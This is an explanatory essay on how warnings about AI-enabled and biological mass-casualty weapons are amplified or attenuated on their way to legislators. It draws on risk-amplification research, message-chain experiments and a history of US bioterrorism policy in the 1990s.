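# How AI catastrophe claims are amplified or attenuated on their way into policy

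## How can a warning change between the expert and the legislator?

Scientists, AI companies and government officials have warned that artificial intelligence could help people make or use weapons that kill on a large scale. Legislators act on such warnings but seldom read or hear them in the expert's original words. A finding about what an AI system can do reaches them through summaries, news stories, staff memos and speeches, and everyone who passes it on decides what to keep. Risk researchers use the term *social amplification of risk* for the process by which people and institutions strengthen or weaken concern about a hazard as they pass on or respond to information about it. They call the weakening *attenuation*. The idea dates from 1988 and grew out of disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and pollution. Researchers have since applied it to vaccines, opioids and fracking, as Kasperson,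 Webler and colleagues (2022) recount in *The social amplification of risk framework*.

### The parts of a warning

A full warning about AI and weapons has about seven parts. Here is an invented one, with invented numbers:

> Within three years, an AI system without safeguards could help a small group with graduate training in biology to produce a dangerous pathogen. For a group that wants to cause mass death and already has a working laboratory, the chance of success would rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A successful attack could kill thousands of people.

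| Part | In the example | What a listener may hear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system helps to produce a pathogen | AI is dangerous in some unspecified way |
| Actor | A small group with graduate training | Anyone with a computer |
| Intent | The group wants to cause mass death | Everyone able to attack will attack |
| Probability | 1 in 100 becomes 2 in 100 | Success is likely, or certain |
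| Harm | Thousands of deaths | Anything from a few illnesses to the end of humanity |
| Time frame | Within three years | Now, or at no particular time |
| Conditions | No safeguards; a working laboratory | Any AI product, in anyone's hands |

Probability is the part of a warning that is easiest to distort without lying. "AI doubles the chance of a successful attack" is a correct description of the example, but it omits that the group would still fail 98 times in 100. An AI system's *uplift* is how much it adds to a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools already available. In the example, the uplift is one extra success in every hundred attempts. "Doubles" would be equally correct if the chance had risen from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 40 percent to 80 percent.

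Dropping a qualifier can also weaken a warning. Suppose a company reports that its present model gave untrained people no measurable help with a dangerous task. If "present" and "untrained" are left out, a legislator hears that AI gives no help to anyone.

### Routes into a legislature

A claim can reach a legislator by several routes, and each can change the seven parts in different ways. Testimony is the most visible route. In the US Congress, a witness at a committee hearing normally submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and then takes questions. The written statement may include all the conditions, but members may remember a sentence from an answer given on the spot. Staff briefings happen mostly in private. An expert or lobbyist talks to a member's or committee's aides, who write a memo, and the member may read a page of it. Outsiders can rarely compare that page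 with what the expert said.

The signatories of an open letter have to agree on one short text, so any condition they disagree about may be deleted. Government agencies write longer reports, which colleagues and superiors review before release. Where the evidence is secret, legislators without clearance see only a public version. AI companies publish risk reports that describe how they tested their own models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they put in place. These reports can state conditions precisely, but they are long and technical, and the company chooses both the tests and the wording. Journalists draw on all of these documents, and their coverage reaches legislators both directly and through constituents.

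Because the routes are connected, one test result may come to look like three independent confirmations. For example, a reporter reads a company's report, an aide reads the reporter's article, and a legislator uses the aide's memo to question a witness.

### The social amplification framework

In the field's founding paper, *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) noted that last effect: people put more faith in a factual statement when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. They wanted to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause strong public concern and heavy losses. Their leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radioactivity it released would probably kill no one. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, and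 the whole nuclear industry faced stricter regulation and more public opposition afterwards.

Kasperson and colleagues took their vocabulary from communications theory. A source sends out *signals*, which together make up a message. A transmitter decodes the signals, strengthens some, weakens or deletes others, adds a few and sends on a new set. A report on air pollution might contain four kinds of signal: the daily quantity of a pollutant (a fact), the conclusion that this quantity threatens health (an inference), a note that it exceeds the permitted level (an evaluation) and a mention of "big business" (a symbol). They suspected that adding or deleting symbols was the most powerful single way to change a message's force. They also thought that a prestigious source could, at least for a while, make up for trivial content, which is relevant when a two-sentence letter comes with a list of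 famous signatories.

An *amplification station* is any person or body that receives a risk claim, alters it and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues listed news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, personal networks and public agencies, among others. A station can change a message when taking it in and again when recasting it for the next audience. Their list begins with the scientist who makes the technical assessment, and their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1984 assessment of ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Because public anxiety about food and groundwater was high, the agency concentrated on those two pathways, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source of exposure. From the start, politicians and journalists therefore heard only about contaminated food and water, not about exposure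 through the air. Later versions of a warning can be compared with the expert's first statement, but that statement may already reflect what the expert expected people to care about.

Amplification then proceeds in two stages: information about the risk passes between stations, and society responds to it.

Four attributes of the information matter as a warning passes from expert to legislator. The first is *volume*. Heavy coverage draws attention to a hazard and away from competing ones, and it revives memories of earlier failures, whether or not the individual stories are accurate. The second is *dispute*. When experts argue in public, listeners conclude that nobody understands the hazard well, and if they already fear it, their concern is likely to grow. A sceptical witness may therefore increase the concern of legislators who are already worried. The third is *dramatization*, the usual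 complaint of media critics, as when reports during the Three Mile Island accident said that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. The last is *symbolic connotation*, the images a word evokes regardless of what the speaker intended, as "dump" does for a waste facility.

It is unclear how much each of the four attributes contributes. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues credit a study of offshore wind disputes, published in the same journal issue, with the first close examination of them, more than thirty years after the original paper. Evidence that the tone of coverage matters is easier to find, including for AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports an experiment on health advice from generative AI. Coverage that played up the risks made people perceive more danger, while cues that the advice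 came from a professional model made them perceive less.

In the response stage, Kasperson and colleagues proposed four pathways by which people turn information into concern or action:

- People use *heuristics and values*. Nobody can weigh every hazard in full, so they rely on mental shortcuts, and their values settle which risks deserve attention at all.
- *Social group relationships* come into play once a risk enters a political conflict. Partisans harden their rhetoric and recruit allies, and the positions they take become anchors that later evidence does not easily shift.
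- An event has *signal value* to the extent that people take it to show that a risk is new, or worse than they had thought. A train wreck that kills many may cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident in a laboratory working with recombinant DNA may cause a great deal. Kasperson and colleagues also gave the example of officials who resign on grounds of conscience, which the public may read as proof that managers are hiding something.
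- *Stigma* attaches to places and technologies that people associate with contamination or danger, and the usual reaction to it is avoidance.

The consequences of a warning spread outward like ripples. Switzerland once recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French rivals were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than a quarter. Some ripples increase the hazard itself. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and these are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation. Kasperson and colleagues also counted political pressure and changes in regulation as ripples. In their scheme, a legislature is therefore a station that reshapes the warning, and the law it passes is one of the warning's effects. New audiences may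 in turn read that law as evidence that the danger is grave.

### Attenuation

The developers of the social amplification of risk framework meant it to cover attenuation as well as amplification, though its name has led many readers to expect a theory of hype. Their 1988 examples of attenuated risks were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic substances found in peanut butter. All were well documented but met with little concern. They argued that some attenuation is indispensable, since no one could get through a day while attending to every hazard. It becomes a problem when it delays protection that people need. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, repeated that individuals and groups can attenuate a risk as they process information about it.

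According to the 2022 review, most of the literature concerns amplification, although attenuation is just as prevalent. One of the review's cases of attenuation is the US opioid crisis. Warning signals grew stronger for years before 2011 while the public response stayed muted, and the crisis grew into a national health emergency.

Network experiments show that reassurance can spread faster than warning. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, connected participants could send one another "safe" or "danger" signals, while one informant knew whether a simulated disaster was coming. Safe signals spread significantly faster, and whether a signal was true made no meaningful difference to its speed, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a related study, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*,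 groups played repeatedly. False "safe" signals reached further than true "danger" signals in the first round with a disaster, but warnings travelled further after that round. The groups improved by experiencing the hazard, which a legislature considering mass-casualty weapons would much rather avoid.

### Messages passed along a chain

The most direct tests of the 1988 paper's hypotheses pass information from person to person, as in the children's game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 such chains in Germany, with about ten people in each. The topic was triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute and which the participants knew almost nothing about. The first person in each chain read six media articles on it for 18 minutes, then discussed it with a second person for as long as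 they liked, with the articles no longer on screen. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The researchers recorded every conversation and tracked 61 pieces of information through the transcripts.

In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three survived to the end, all distorted. Later speakers introduced seven new units, two of which survived. Losses were heaviest over the first two links, after which each unit had roughly a 20 percent chance of disappearing at every step. At that rate, a detail has about a one-in-three chance of lasting five more steps. The kind of information made no significant difference to its survival, which is a problem for claims that depend on conditions. For example, the coding scheme had a class for side effects seen in mice, and a speaker who remembers "cancer" but forgets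 "in mice" passes on a different claim. The chains also diverged. Any two messages at the first position differed, on average, in about half their content, rising to 87 percent by the tenth. One chain ended up focused on breast-feeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

The messages lost much more of their content than of their slant. Two coders marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Negative and positive statements both became rarer along the chain, but positive ones declined more. The researchers' fitted curves show the volume of negative statements falling to about 24 percent of the original by the tenth position, and that of positive statements to 11 percent. These are averages over people who behaved quite differently. Most made the message more alarming and some made it more reassuring. The direction tended to match the speaker's own view of the risk,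 though the correlation was modest (0.25).

Listeners moved toward the message they received. Moussaïd and colleagues put this in a simple formula, with concern and the negative share of the message both on a scale from 0 to 1:

*new concern = old concern + s × (negative share of message − old concern)*

Here *s* measures how much a message influences the listener, from 0 (the listener ignores it) to 1 (the listener adopts it completely). In the experiment, *s* was 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative would therefore move to 0.58, and would then slant the next message toward that new position. When the researchers simulated long chains of people who shared the same initial leaning, the message drifted toward that leaning even if it started out neutral or leaned the other way. After 50 retellings, nearly every message had become strongly alarming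 or strongly reassuring. In an evenly balanced group, chance alone could push the message in either direction.

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared how people pass on information about a dreaded topic, nuclear energy, and a milder one, food additives. The 154 participants wrote messages in 14 chains, seven for each topic. Each chain began with four documents that balanced dangers against advantages, and some participants were given the original documents again partway through. Over the whole experiment, 74 percent of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear energy chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that dreaded topics become negative faster, but their figures don't establish this, because they found no significant difference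 between the two trends (p = 0.62). The safer reading is that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall.

At the sixth position each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in each branch read the fifth person's message, but in one branch they also read the original balanced documents. Reading the documents cut the rate of distortion from 61 percent to 20 percent. However, people who read them still wrote more negative messages than the first participants had, and their messages were not detectably less negative than those of people who hadn't read them. With only seven chains per topic, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate reduction in negativity, so Jagiello and Hills's description of re-exposure as "ineffectual" is probably too strong.

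A third experiment, reported in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), studied one link of a triclosan chain with 146 participants, half of whom first had to speak and do sums in front of an audience. The influence value was 0.43 in the unstressed group, close to the earlier result, and 0.23 in the stressed group, whose messages were also less negative. So pressure does not automatically make people more alarmist, although those who *felt* more stressed did report more concern. In the articles, 36 percent of statements were negative, 9 percent positive and 55 percent neutral. In the unstressed group's messages, 43 percent were negative, 13 percent positive and 44 percent neutral. Negative statements therefore rose as a share of all statements but fell slightly, from about 80 percent to 77, as a share of evaluative statements,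 which is the measure Moussaïd and colleagues used. The clearest loss was of neutral statements, which include much of what tells a legislator how a test worked.

These participants were mostly young adults, many of them students, and none briefed decision-makers for a living. They had no expertise to draw on and no reputation to lose. A committee aide can keep the document open, call its author and ask a second expert, and political opponents have a strong incentive to expose mistakes. In practice, information also travels through overlapping contacts rather than a single chain. A claim's content should therefore survive better in policymaking than when people retell it from memory.

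There is less reason for confidence about slant. The closest match to an aide with the report on the desk is Jagiello and Hills's test of rereading the original documents, which improved the facts in people's messages but did not remove the slant. Participants who rated their own knowledge higher passed on less negative messages and changed their minds less. On nuclear energy, though, the effect of knowledge on the messages was not statistically significant, and even the best-informed third of the sample claimed only "some" to "advanced" knowledge, on a scale where having read more than five articles or one book counted as moderate. Aides also tend to work among people who share their party's outlook, and this arrangement produced the most extreme drift in the simulations. There is little direct evidence on aides. According to the 2022 review, research on the framework has rarely looked at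 government actors. One exception it cites found that climate resilience officers in large American cities deliberately made their messages stronger or milder, depending on whether the audience leaned toward panic or denial.

### What is being amplified?

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that risk does not divide into a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one. They held that public responses help determine how large a risk is and can even correct technical assessments, which leave out things people reasonably care about, such as fairness and trust in those in charge. But they open the same paper with hazards that cause outsized concern despite being minor "as assessed by technical experts". Calling concern outsized or amplified requires a baseline to compare it with, and they had apparently denied that one exists.

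The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised versions of this objection within the year, and it has persisted. *It was like the Titanic*, an essay from the James Hutton Institute, asks whether "amplified" means "louder" or "riskier". If amplification means that people make too much noise about a hazard, the framework needs a standard for the right amount, and it has none. A researcher can count how often people mention the Zika virus on Twitter without learning how many mentions would be too many. If amplification means that the hazard does more damage, attenuation ought to mean that it does less, yet ignored hazards often do the most. The essay's example is the Grenfell Tower fire in London, where people agreed only after the disaster that the danger had been underrated. The terms also have political uses, because calling a risk "amplified" discredits those who worry about it, while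 calling it "attenuated" is a demand for action.

In *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, Busby and Duckett (2012) drew a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty. They argued that amplification is something people attribute to one another to explain why they respond differently, rather than an objective property of anyone's response. *Risk, flora and fauna*, a conference paper drawing on interviews and focus groups about animal disease, extends the point to experts. The scientists and risk managers in that study called for risk-based policy but acknowledged that other things also drove policy, including their own groups' interests.

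Defenders reply that critics are judging a framework as if it were a theory. Its purpose is to bring together psychological, cultural and technical findings and to suggest hypotheses, and Kasperson and colleagues argued in 2022 that it can do this without predicting anything. *The logical structure of the social amplification of risk framework (SARF)* (2010) describes it as still the most comprehensive tool available for the study of risk. The defenders' reply is sound within limits, since one can describe how a message gained symbols and lost conditions at each station without knowing the true size of the danger. But it also concedes the critics' main point. The opioid researchers in the 2022 review met this problem when they found that the framework helped them organise the history but gave them no way to judge whether society's response had been appropriate.

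Despite the dispute, a retold claim can be judged on two separate measures, fidelity and accuracy. *Fidelity* is how closely the claim matches what its original source said, including any conditions attached. Readers can assess it by comparing the two texts, without taking a view on the real danger. If a senator turns a report's "a trained group with a laboratory" into "anyone with a laptop", the senator has amplified the report, even if the new version happens to be true. *Accuracy* is how well a claim matches the evidence or what later happened. It is harder to judge because evidence about rare attacks is scarce and a single outcome seldom refutes a probability. Forecasters need many predictions before they can check their *calibration*, the match between the chances they stated and how often the events occurred.

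A faithful retelling can spread an expert's mistake, and a careless one can be more accurate than its source, for instance if the expert was too cautious and the exaggeration happened to correct for it. Complaints about "hype" usually confuse faithfulness to the source with accuracy about the danger. Someone shows that a politician garbled a study and concludes that the danger is small, or shows that the danger is real and excuses the garbling. Busby and Duckett's observation is a useful check here, because the person who makes the accusation generally has a position of their own to defend.

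### Harm and likelihood

People can distort a warning while repeating every number correctly if they confuse two kinds of estimate. A *vulnerability assessment* estimates the harm an attack would do if it succeeded. A *threat assessment* estimates who has the intent and ability to attack, and how likely an attack is. In the invented warning, "thousands of deaths" is part of a vulnerability assessment. The group's training, laboratory, wishes and chance of success are part of a threat assessment, but an incomplete one, because the warning does not give the chance that such a group exists and makes an attempt.

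Suppose the chance that a group attempts an attack is 1 in 20 over the three years. The AI system raises such a group's probability of success by 1 in 100, so it adds 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000, to the probability of a successful attack. A legislator who is told this figure could reasonably think it far too high when thousands of lives are at stake, and vote for a strict law. A legislator who has heard only that "AI could enable an attack that kills thousands" has a vulnerability assessment and must guess the likelihood, and vivid outcomes tend to seem probable.

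The two kinds of estimate also come from different people. Biologists and public health modellers can work out what a pathogen would do to a city, but intelligence analysts and terrorism researchers have to judge who wants to release one. A test of an AI model's uplift helps them assess ability, not intent. The same separation applies to the US bioterrorism warnings of the 1990s, which also dealt with small groups and very large casualties. Confusing the two estimates can also lead officials to understate the danger. "No terrorist group has tried this" is a statement about threat, and an official who offers it as proof that an attack would do little harm is mistaking it for an estimate of consequences.

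## How did bioterrorism become a leading US security concern in the 1990s?

In the early 1990s, US officials thought of biological weapons as something a hostile state might use against soldiers, while terrorists used guns and bombs. The terrorism specialist Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, had written in 1975 that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", and that was still the conventional wisdom. By January 1999, President Bill Clinton was warning the public about biological attack and asking Congress for $10 billion to fight terrorism and protect vital infrastructure. Officials were telling one another that a biological attack was only a matter of time.

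The fullest account of the change is *Terrorists and biological weapons* by Susan Wright (2006), a historian of science. She worked from hearings, reports, memoirs, broadcasts and interviews with nine participants. She disapproves of much that she describes. She calls one side "alarmists" and the other "skeptics", and she wrote after US forces had searched Iraq for biological weapons and found none. Her claims about causes are more open to argument than her record of who said what and when, which readers can check against the documents.

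Experts were warning about bioterrorism before 1995. In 1991 and 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency for science and technology, published two reports on terrorism, and the second urged the government to develop vaccines and detectors for civilians as well as troops. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning molecular biologist, sat on the advisory panel for both. He made the same case to the national security adviser in 1990 and to the Pentagon in 1993. In November 1993 Frank Young, who ran the emergency office of the Public Health Service, held an exercise that simulated an anthrax attack on a subway and concluded that civilian defences were "woefully inadequate". These warnings led to almost no action. Much the same people kept giving much the same warning after March 1995, and the government then acted on it.

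### Aum Shinrikyo and the "threshold"

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. They killed 12 people and sickened about a thousand, and several thousand more went to hospital out of anxiety. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but investigators then learned that the cult had also tried and failed several times to attack people with anthrax. Aum had some 50,000 followers, assets of about $1 billion and around 20 scientists with graduate degrees.

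Lederberg called the attack a "threshold". He thought it had weakened a taboo and that terrorists would now use any means they could find. Others thought it an aberration, because Aum was a rich cult with a leader obsessed by poison, in a country whose government was reluctant to interfere with religion. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, told the Senate that Aum had failed to produce a biological weapon despite nearly unlimited money, and that this showed how hard the task was for a small group. Robert Kupperman, a former government scientist who had warned of such attacks for years, conceded in 1995 that a number of analysts, "including myself", had probably overstated their likelihood. Jenkins said the following year that the attack had "discredited disbelievers" but had not vindicated people who thought chemical and biological terrorism inevitable.

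The two sides largely agreed about the facts. Aum was good evidence that a terrorist group could want mass death, but also that such a group could struggle to use biological weapons. Both points belong in a threat assessment, but officials retelling the story tended to leave out the difficulty. Bruce Hoffman, another RAND specialist, recalled hearing senior officials at talk after talk cite Aum as proof that terrorists had crossed a threshold and that the weapons were easy to use.

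### From a directive to a law

Richard Clarke, of the National Security Council staff, chaired the interagency group on terrorism. In April 1995, a month after the Tokyo subway attack, American antigovernment militants killed 168 people with a bomb in Oklahoma City. Clarke and his staff then drafted a secret order on counterterrorism, Presidential Decision Directive 39 (PDD-39), which Clinton issued in June. Clarke proposed a clause that gave the "highest priority" to dealing with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in terrorist hands. By his account, nobody objected, though some people found the wording "odd" given the weapons terrorists had actually used.

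Five days after the directive, Clinton said at the United Nations' fiftieth anniversary that the discovery of laboratories making biological weapons for terrorists demonstrated a "dangerous link". In July, Young and a colleague gathered some 400 officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan for a seminar. Clarke, speaking by video, quoted the president's speech at length and then cited the directive's paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, which he had written himself. To an official in the room, the president, the directive and Clarke would have seemed to be three separate authorities in agreement.

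William Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the United States until President Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969, told the same seminar that the question was not "if terrorists will use biological warfare, but when and where". Senate staff put nearly the same sentence into an official statement in March 1996, and Michael Osterholm, of the Minnesota health department, said it on national television in February 1998. Later that year James Hughes, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Congress that "many experts" believed it. Defense Secretary William Cohen repeated the point in a newspaper article in July 1999. Andrew Bacevich's critical essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000), opens with that article. The claim doesn't specify who would attack, when, or on what scale. A single salad bar poisoning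 in the next fifty years would make it true, yet the speakers used it to argue for defences against mass death.

The Senate statement came out of hearings on the lessons of Aum that Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, held in 1995 and 1996. Their staff consulted both Patrick and Lederberg beforehand, but neither testified. The staff decided that Patrick was "too scary for the American people", and Lederberg declined because he did not want to scare them. The public record was therefore milder than what the aides had heard in private, which is an example of attenuation in a history that is mostly about amplification.

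Witnesses at the hearings were more cautious than the staff were in their conclusions. CIA director John Deutch said terrorists were becoming more willing to attack civilians, but under questioning he would not say that any state was known to be giving them such weapons. Leitenberg argued that states remained a greater danger than terrorists. Nunn then asked his staff to report on how well the government could respond to an attack, but not on how likely one was. Their report assessed vulnerability, with the sentence about "if" and "when" standing in for a threat assessment.

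Congress was still hard to persuade. Nunn's aide John Sopko remembered that "we could hardly get a dime" for preparing cities, and that colleagues doubted whether terrorists could obtain or use the weapons. The law that passed, the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici amendment to the defence bill for 1997, authorised $42.6 million:

- $16.4 million to train local emergency workers
- $6.6 million for local medical teams
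- $9.8 million for a national rapid-response team
- $9.8 million for testing how well federal, state and local agencies would respond

This was less than 1 percent of the $6.7 billion that Congress approved for counterterrorism that year.

### One estimate and its retellings

In August 1997 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published the special issue on biological weapons that Lederberg had called for a year earlier. In one commentary Richard Danzig, until recently undersecretary of the Navy, and Pamela Berkovsky, a Pentagon aide, wrote that there were "abundant" precursors for attacks by small groups, but they cited only one, Aum. Jeffrey Simon's *Biological Terrorism* (1997), another commentary, argued that proper planning could limit panic and save lives. Simon warned of a new age of terrorism in which cheap, hard-to-detect weapons might cause hundreds of thousands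 or even millions of casualties. Wright noticed that the report Simon cited in support was about something else.

His source was the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study of which countries might acquire such weapons and how the United States could discourage them. The office's staff estimated that a single airplane carrying 100 kilograms of anthrax could kill between one and three million people in a large city on a clear, calm night, and as few as 130,000 in less favourable weather. For comparison, they estimated that a one-megaton hydrogen bomb would kill 570,000 to 1.9 million. According to the note to their figure, which Brookings (2016) reprinted, they assumed "highly efficient" delivery and counted unprotected people. The number is therefore a vulnerability assessment for a kind of attack that nobody had ever observed.

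Simon had some basis for using the figure. The office's director wrote in the foreword that these weapons could give small nations "and even subnational groups" the power to kill on a huge scale. But the rest of the report barely mentioned terrorists. In December 1993 the office published a companion volume, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), on what countries would need to build the weapons. In a footnote to its biological chapter, *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, the staff wrote that they had not considered terrorist groups and referred readers to the office's 1991 report on terrorism. The 1991 report had relied on an earlier paper by Jeffrey Simon for the view that the barriers to biological terrorism were "not insurmountable". The office Simon cited in 1997 had therefore drawn on his own work for that view.

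Other writers repeated the estimate in different forms. Each may have worked from the original or from someone else's version, so their accounts do not form a single chain.

- Simon replaced the state with terrorists and deaths with "casualties", a word that also covers people who fall ill and recover.
- A medical text on anthrax reproduced by Digital Journal has the full range of 130,000 to 3 million and the word "could". Its authors placed it next to a 1970 estimate by the World Health Organization, of 100,000 deaths from half the quantity. They left out the weather, so the reader cannot tell why the highest figure is 23 times the lowest.
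- Wilson, in *Biological Terrorism*, an article in *The Scientist*, called the estimate a "warning" and its lethality "at least matching" that of a hydrogen bomb. This is wrong for the low end, which is less than a quarter of the lowest figure for the bomb.
- A reference-book chapter, *Anthrax Biological Weapons*, has only the range for the best weather. Its author turned "could" into "would" and wrote that the study had "found" these deaths.
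- In the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*, what is apparently the same estimate became one line in a list of facts. The quantity is 250 pounds, where the original was 220, and the line has no range and no conditions, only "more deaths than" a hydrogen bomb.

The large number and the bomb survived best, but all of these passages omit the assumption of highly efficient delivery, on which everything else depended. In the experiments with chains of speakers, the kind of information made no significant difference to whether it survived. Here it seems to have mattered a good deal, although this is partly a selection effect, because a retelling that had lost both the number and the bomb would be hard to recognise. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, which removed one possible source of corrections.

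Lederberg was more careful than several of these writers. In a 1996 editorial, he and Annette Flanagin, a JAMA editor, compared the casualties from biological weapons to those from nuclear weapons, but specified unprotected civilians and added "albeit less reliably". Danzig was much less careful at the 1995 seminar, where he said that a gram of anthrax could kill "at lethality rates measured in millions". The 1993 estimate was for 100,000 times that amount. Danzig may have meant the number of theoretical lethal doses in a gram, but an audience would have understood him to mean deaths.

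### A bag of sugar, a novel and a defector

On 16 November 1997 Cohen appeared on ABC's *This Week* to prepare the public for an announcement that the military would vaccinate its troops against anthrax, in case Iraq used it. He held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that this much anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The bag held less than a fortieth of the quantity in the 1993 estimate. Cohen mentioned neither the weather nor the difficulty of making and spreading the agent, and Wright judges that he greatly overestimated the effect even for an attacker with every advantage. Although the vaccinations were meant to protect soldiers from Iraqi anthrax, his example described an attack on American civilians. Ten days later he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the front line had moved to the American homeland.

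The same month Richard Preston, a *New Yorker* writer, published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a mad scientist infects New York with an engineered virus. Danzig had helped him get access to people in government, and Patrick and Young had advised him. At the end of December Clinton asked Craig Venter, a geneticist who ran a genome research institute, whether terrorists could engineer new diseases. Venter said it was possible and told him to read the novel. It alarmed Clinton, who asked officials for their opinion. A senior Pentagon official replied that the plot was "theoretically plausible". In the spring Preston testified before the Senate intelligence committee. Government advisers had helped make the story convincing, and another part of the government had then confirmed to the president that it could happen, but none of this showed how probable it was.

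Ken Alibek made his first public appearance in February 1998, on the front page of the *New York Times* and in an hour-long ABC broadcast. He had been deputy head of the organisation that concealed much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work, and the CIA had debriefed him in secret since his defection in 1992. When asked how many people the Soviet weapons could have killed, he said everyone on Earth, several times over. His evidence concerned a vast, illegal and well-hidden state programme, but the ABC broadcast went on to discuss terrorists, with guests who described biological weapons as easy to produce. One guest was Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a neo-Nazi organisation who had obtained plague bacteria under false pretences in 1995. Police had arrested him the week before the broadcast with what turned out to be anthrax vaccine. Harris said he knew of armed groups in the United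 States.

A viewer could have drawn the opposite lesson from Alibek, that even a superpower had needed enormous facilities to make biological weapons. There was still good reason for concern, because the Soviet collapse had left many of his former colleagues without secure work, and one of them might sell what he knew.

### The president's experts and the budget

Clarke wanted more money for biological defence, but his superior, National Security Adviser Sandy Berger, doubted that the departments would spend it as intended. Berger said Clarke would first have to scare the Cabinet as thoroughly as he had scared Berger. In March 1998 Clarke put about forty senior officials through a secret exercise in which an incurable engineered virus spread across California and the Southwest. He demanded to know what each department would do, and the officials had few answers. Nobody at the exercise discussed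 whether the virus could exist or whether terrorists could acquire it.

On 10 April Clinton met seven outside experts in front of his Cabinet. Clarke had asked Lederberg, Young and Venter, among others, to help choose them, and all three were in the group. Clinton asked whether the fears were plausible, and the experts said they were. The one partial exception was Barbara Rosenberg, a biologist who wanted the president to strengthen the treaty banning biological weapons. No terrorism specialist took part. Lederberg handed Clinton the JAMA issue.

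Afterwards Young drafted a proposal for about $100 million a year. Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much, and the group asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. Several of the group's members had business interests in the field. In June Clinton requested some $300 million in extra funds for 1999. In August al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people with conventional explosives. Congress then approved most of the request for chemical and biological defence.

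Wright's figures for the Department of Health and Human Services show that the change was sudden. The 1996 and 1997 figures are estimates and cover all of the department's counterterrorism work.

| Fiscal year | Department's funds |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $7 million |
| 1997 | $14 million |
| 1998 | $15.9 million |
| 1999 | $173.1 million |
| 2000 | $278 million |

The White House sought support for its 2000 budget request through a presidential interview in the *New York Times*, a speech Clinton gave at the National Academy of Sciences alongside Lederberg, and a press conference. The $10 billion request consisted of $8.6 billion for combating terrorism and $1.4 billion for protecting critical infrastructure, according to *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened* reported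 that defences against chemical and biological attack also accounted for $1.4 billion. The size of the increase depends on the baseline. GAO compared the $10 billion with the $6.7 billion requested a year earlier, a rise of about half, while Wright puts the increase over 1999 at about 14 percent, probably because she started from what Congress had provided. Clinton requested $235 million for the health department's work against bioterrorism, and Congress provided more.

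### The dissent

GAO had raised doubts well before this. In September 1997 it reported that US intelligence agencies still thought terrorists were less likely to use chemical and biological materials than explosives, because such materials were harder to use and their results were unpredictable, though the likelihood might grow. In December it added that more than forty federal agencies were now involved in counterterrorism and that nobody had set priorities using a sound assessment of threat and risk. GAO was objecting to the government spending billions without having tried to measure the danger, and did not claim that the danger was small.

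In March 1999 a GAO official told the Senate that the group that had drawn up the health department's list of needs consisted entirely of health and medical people. Paul Pillar, deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, recalled that emergency exercises always featured a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one, and he thought this diverted money from measures that could save more lives. He also objected to the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" because it implied mass casualties, when past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists had caused few or none and an ordinary bomb could cause many.

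Jenkins made the most general criticism in April 1999. He argued that a society's vulnerabilities are infinite and that analysts who start from them will always find a worst case, which listeners come to treat as an imminent threat.

Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist who had inspected Iraqi facilities for the United Nations, is harder to place on either side. In 1990 he had concluded that terrorists would probably acquire biological weapons fairly soon. *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Zilinskas, 1999), his testimony to a House subcommittee, divided the danger by type of attack. He considered contamination of food or water "highly probable" over the next five years, with casualties ranging from a few to hundreds. He gave a low probability to an airborne attack, which might injure thousands, because most groups would find it too difficult and Aum had "failed utterly". This forecast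 is more useful to a legislator than "not if but when" because it specifies an actor, a method, a scale and a date, and a later reader can check it.

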